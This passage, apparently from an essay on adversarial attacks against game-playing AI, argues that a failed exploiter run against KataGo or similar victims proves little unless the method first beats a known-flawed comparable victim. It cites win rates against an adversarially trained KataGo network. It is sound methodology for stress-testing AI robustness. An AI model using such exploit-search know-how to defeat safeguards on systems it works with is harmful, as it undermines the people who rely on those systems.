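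The KataGo victim given nine rounds of adversarial training is an even clearer example. At 4,096 visits, two exploiters won only 4% and 5% of their games against it, but a third, with much more training, won 59%. From the first two results alone, Tseng and colleagues might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made this victim safe.

A failed run is more convincing if the same method has beaten a comparable victim with a known flaw. Timbers and colleagues found simple poker opponents very useful for this while developing their algorithm, because they already knew how much a best response would win. In the chess experiment, the exploiter beat an early version of the victim, which showed that the program worked but not that it could find a flaw in a stronger player. In Go, the 2022 KataGo network is now a good test case. If a new method can't learn to beat that network, its failure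 against a newer one is very weak evidence that the newer one has no exploitable flaw.
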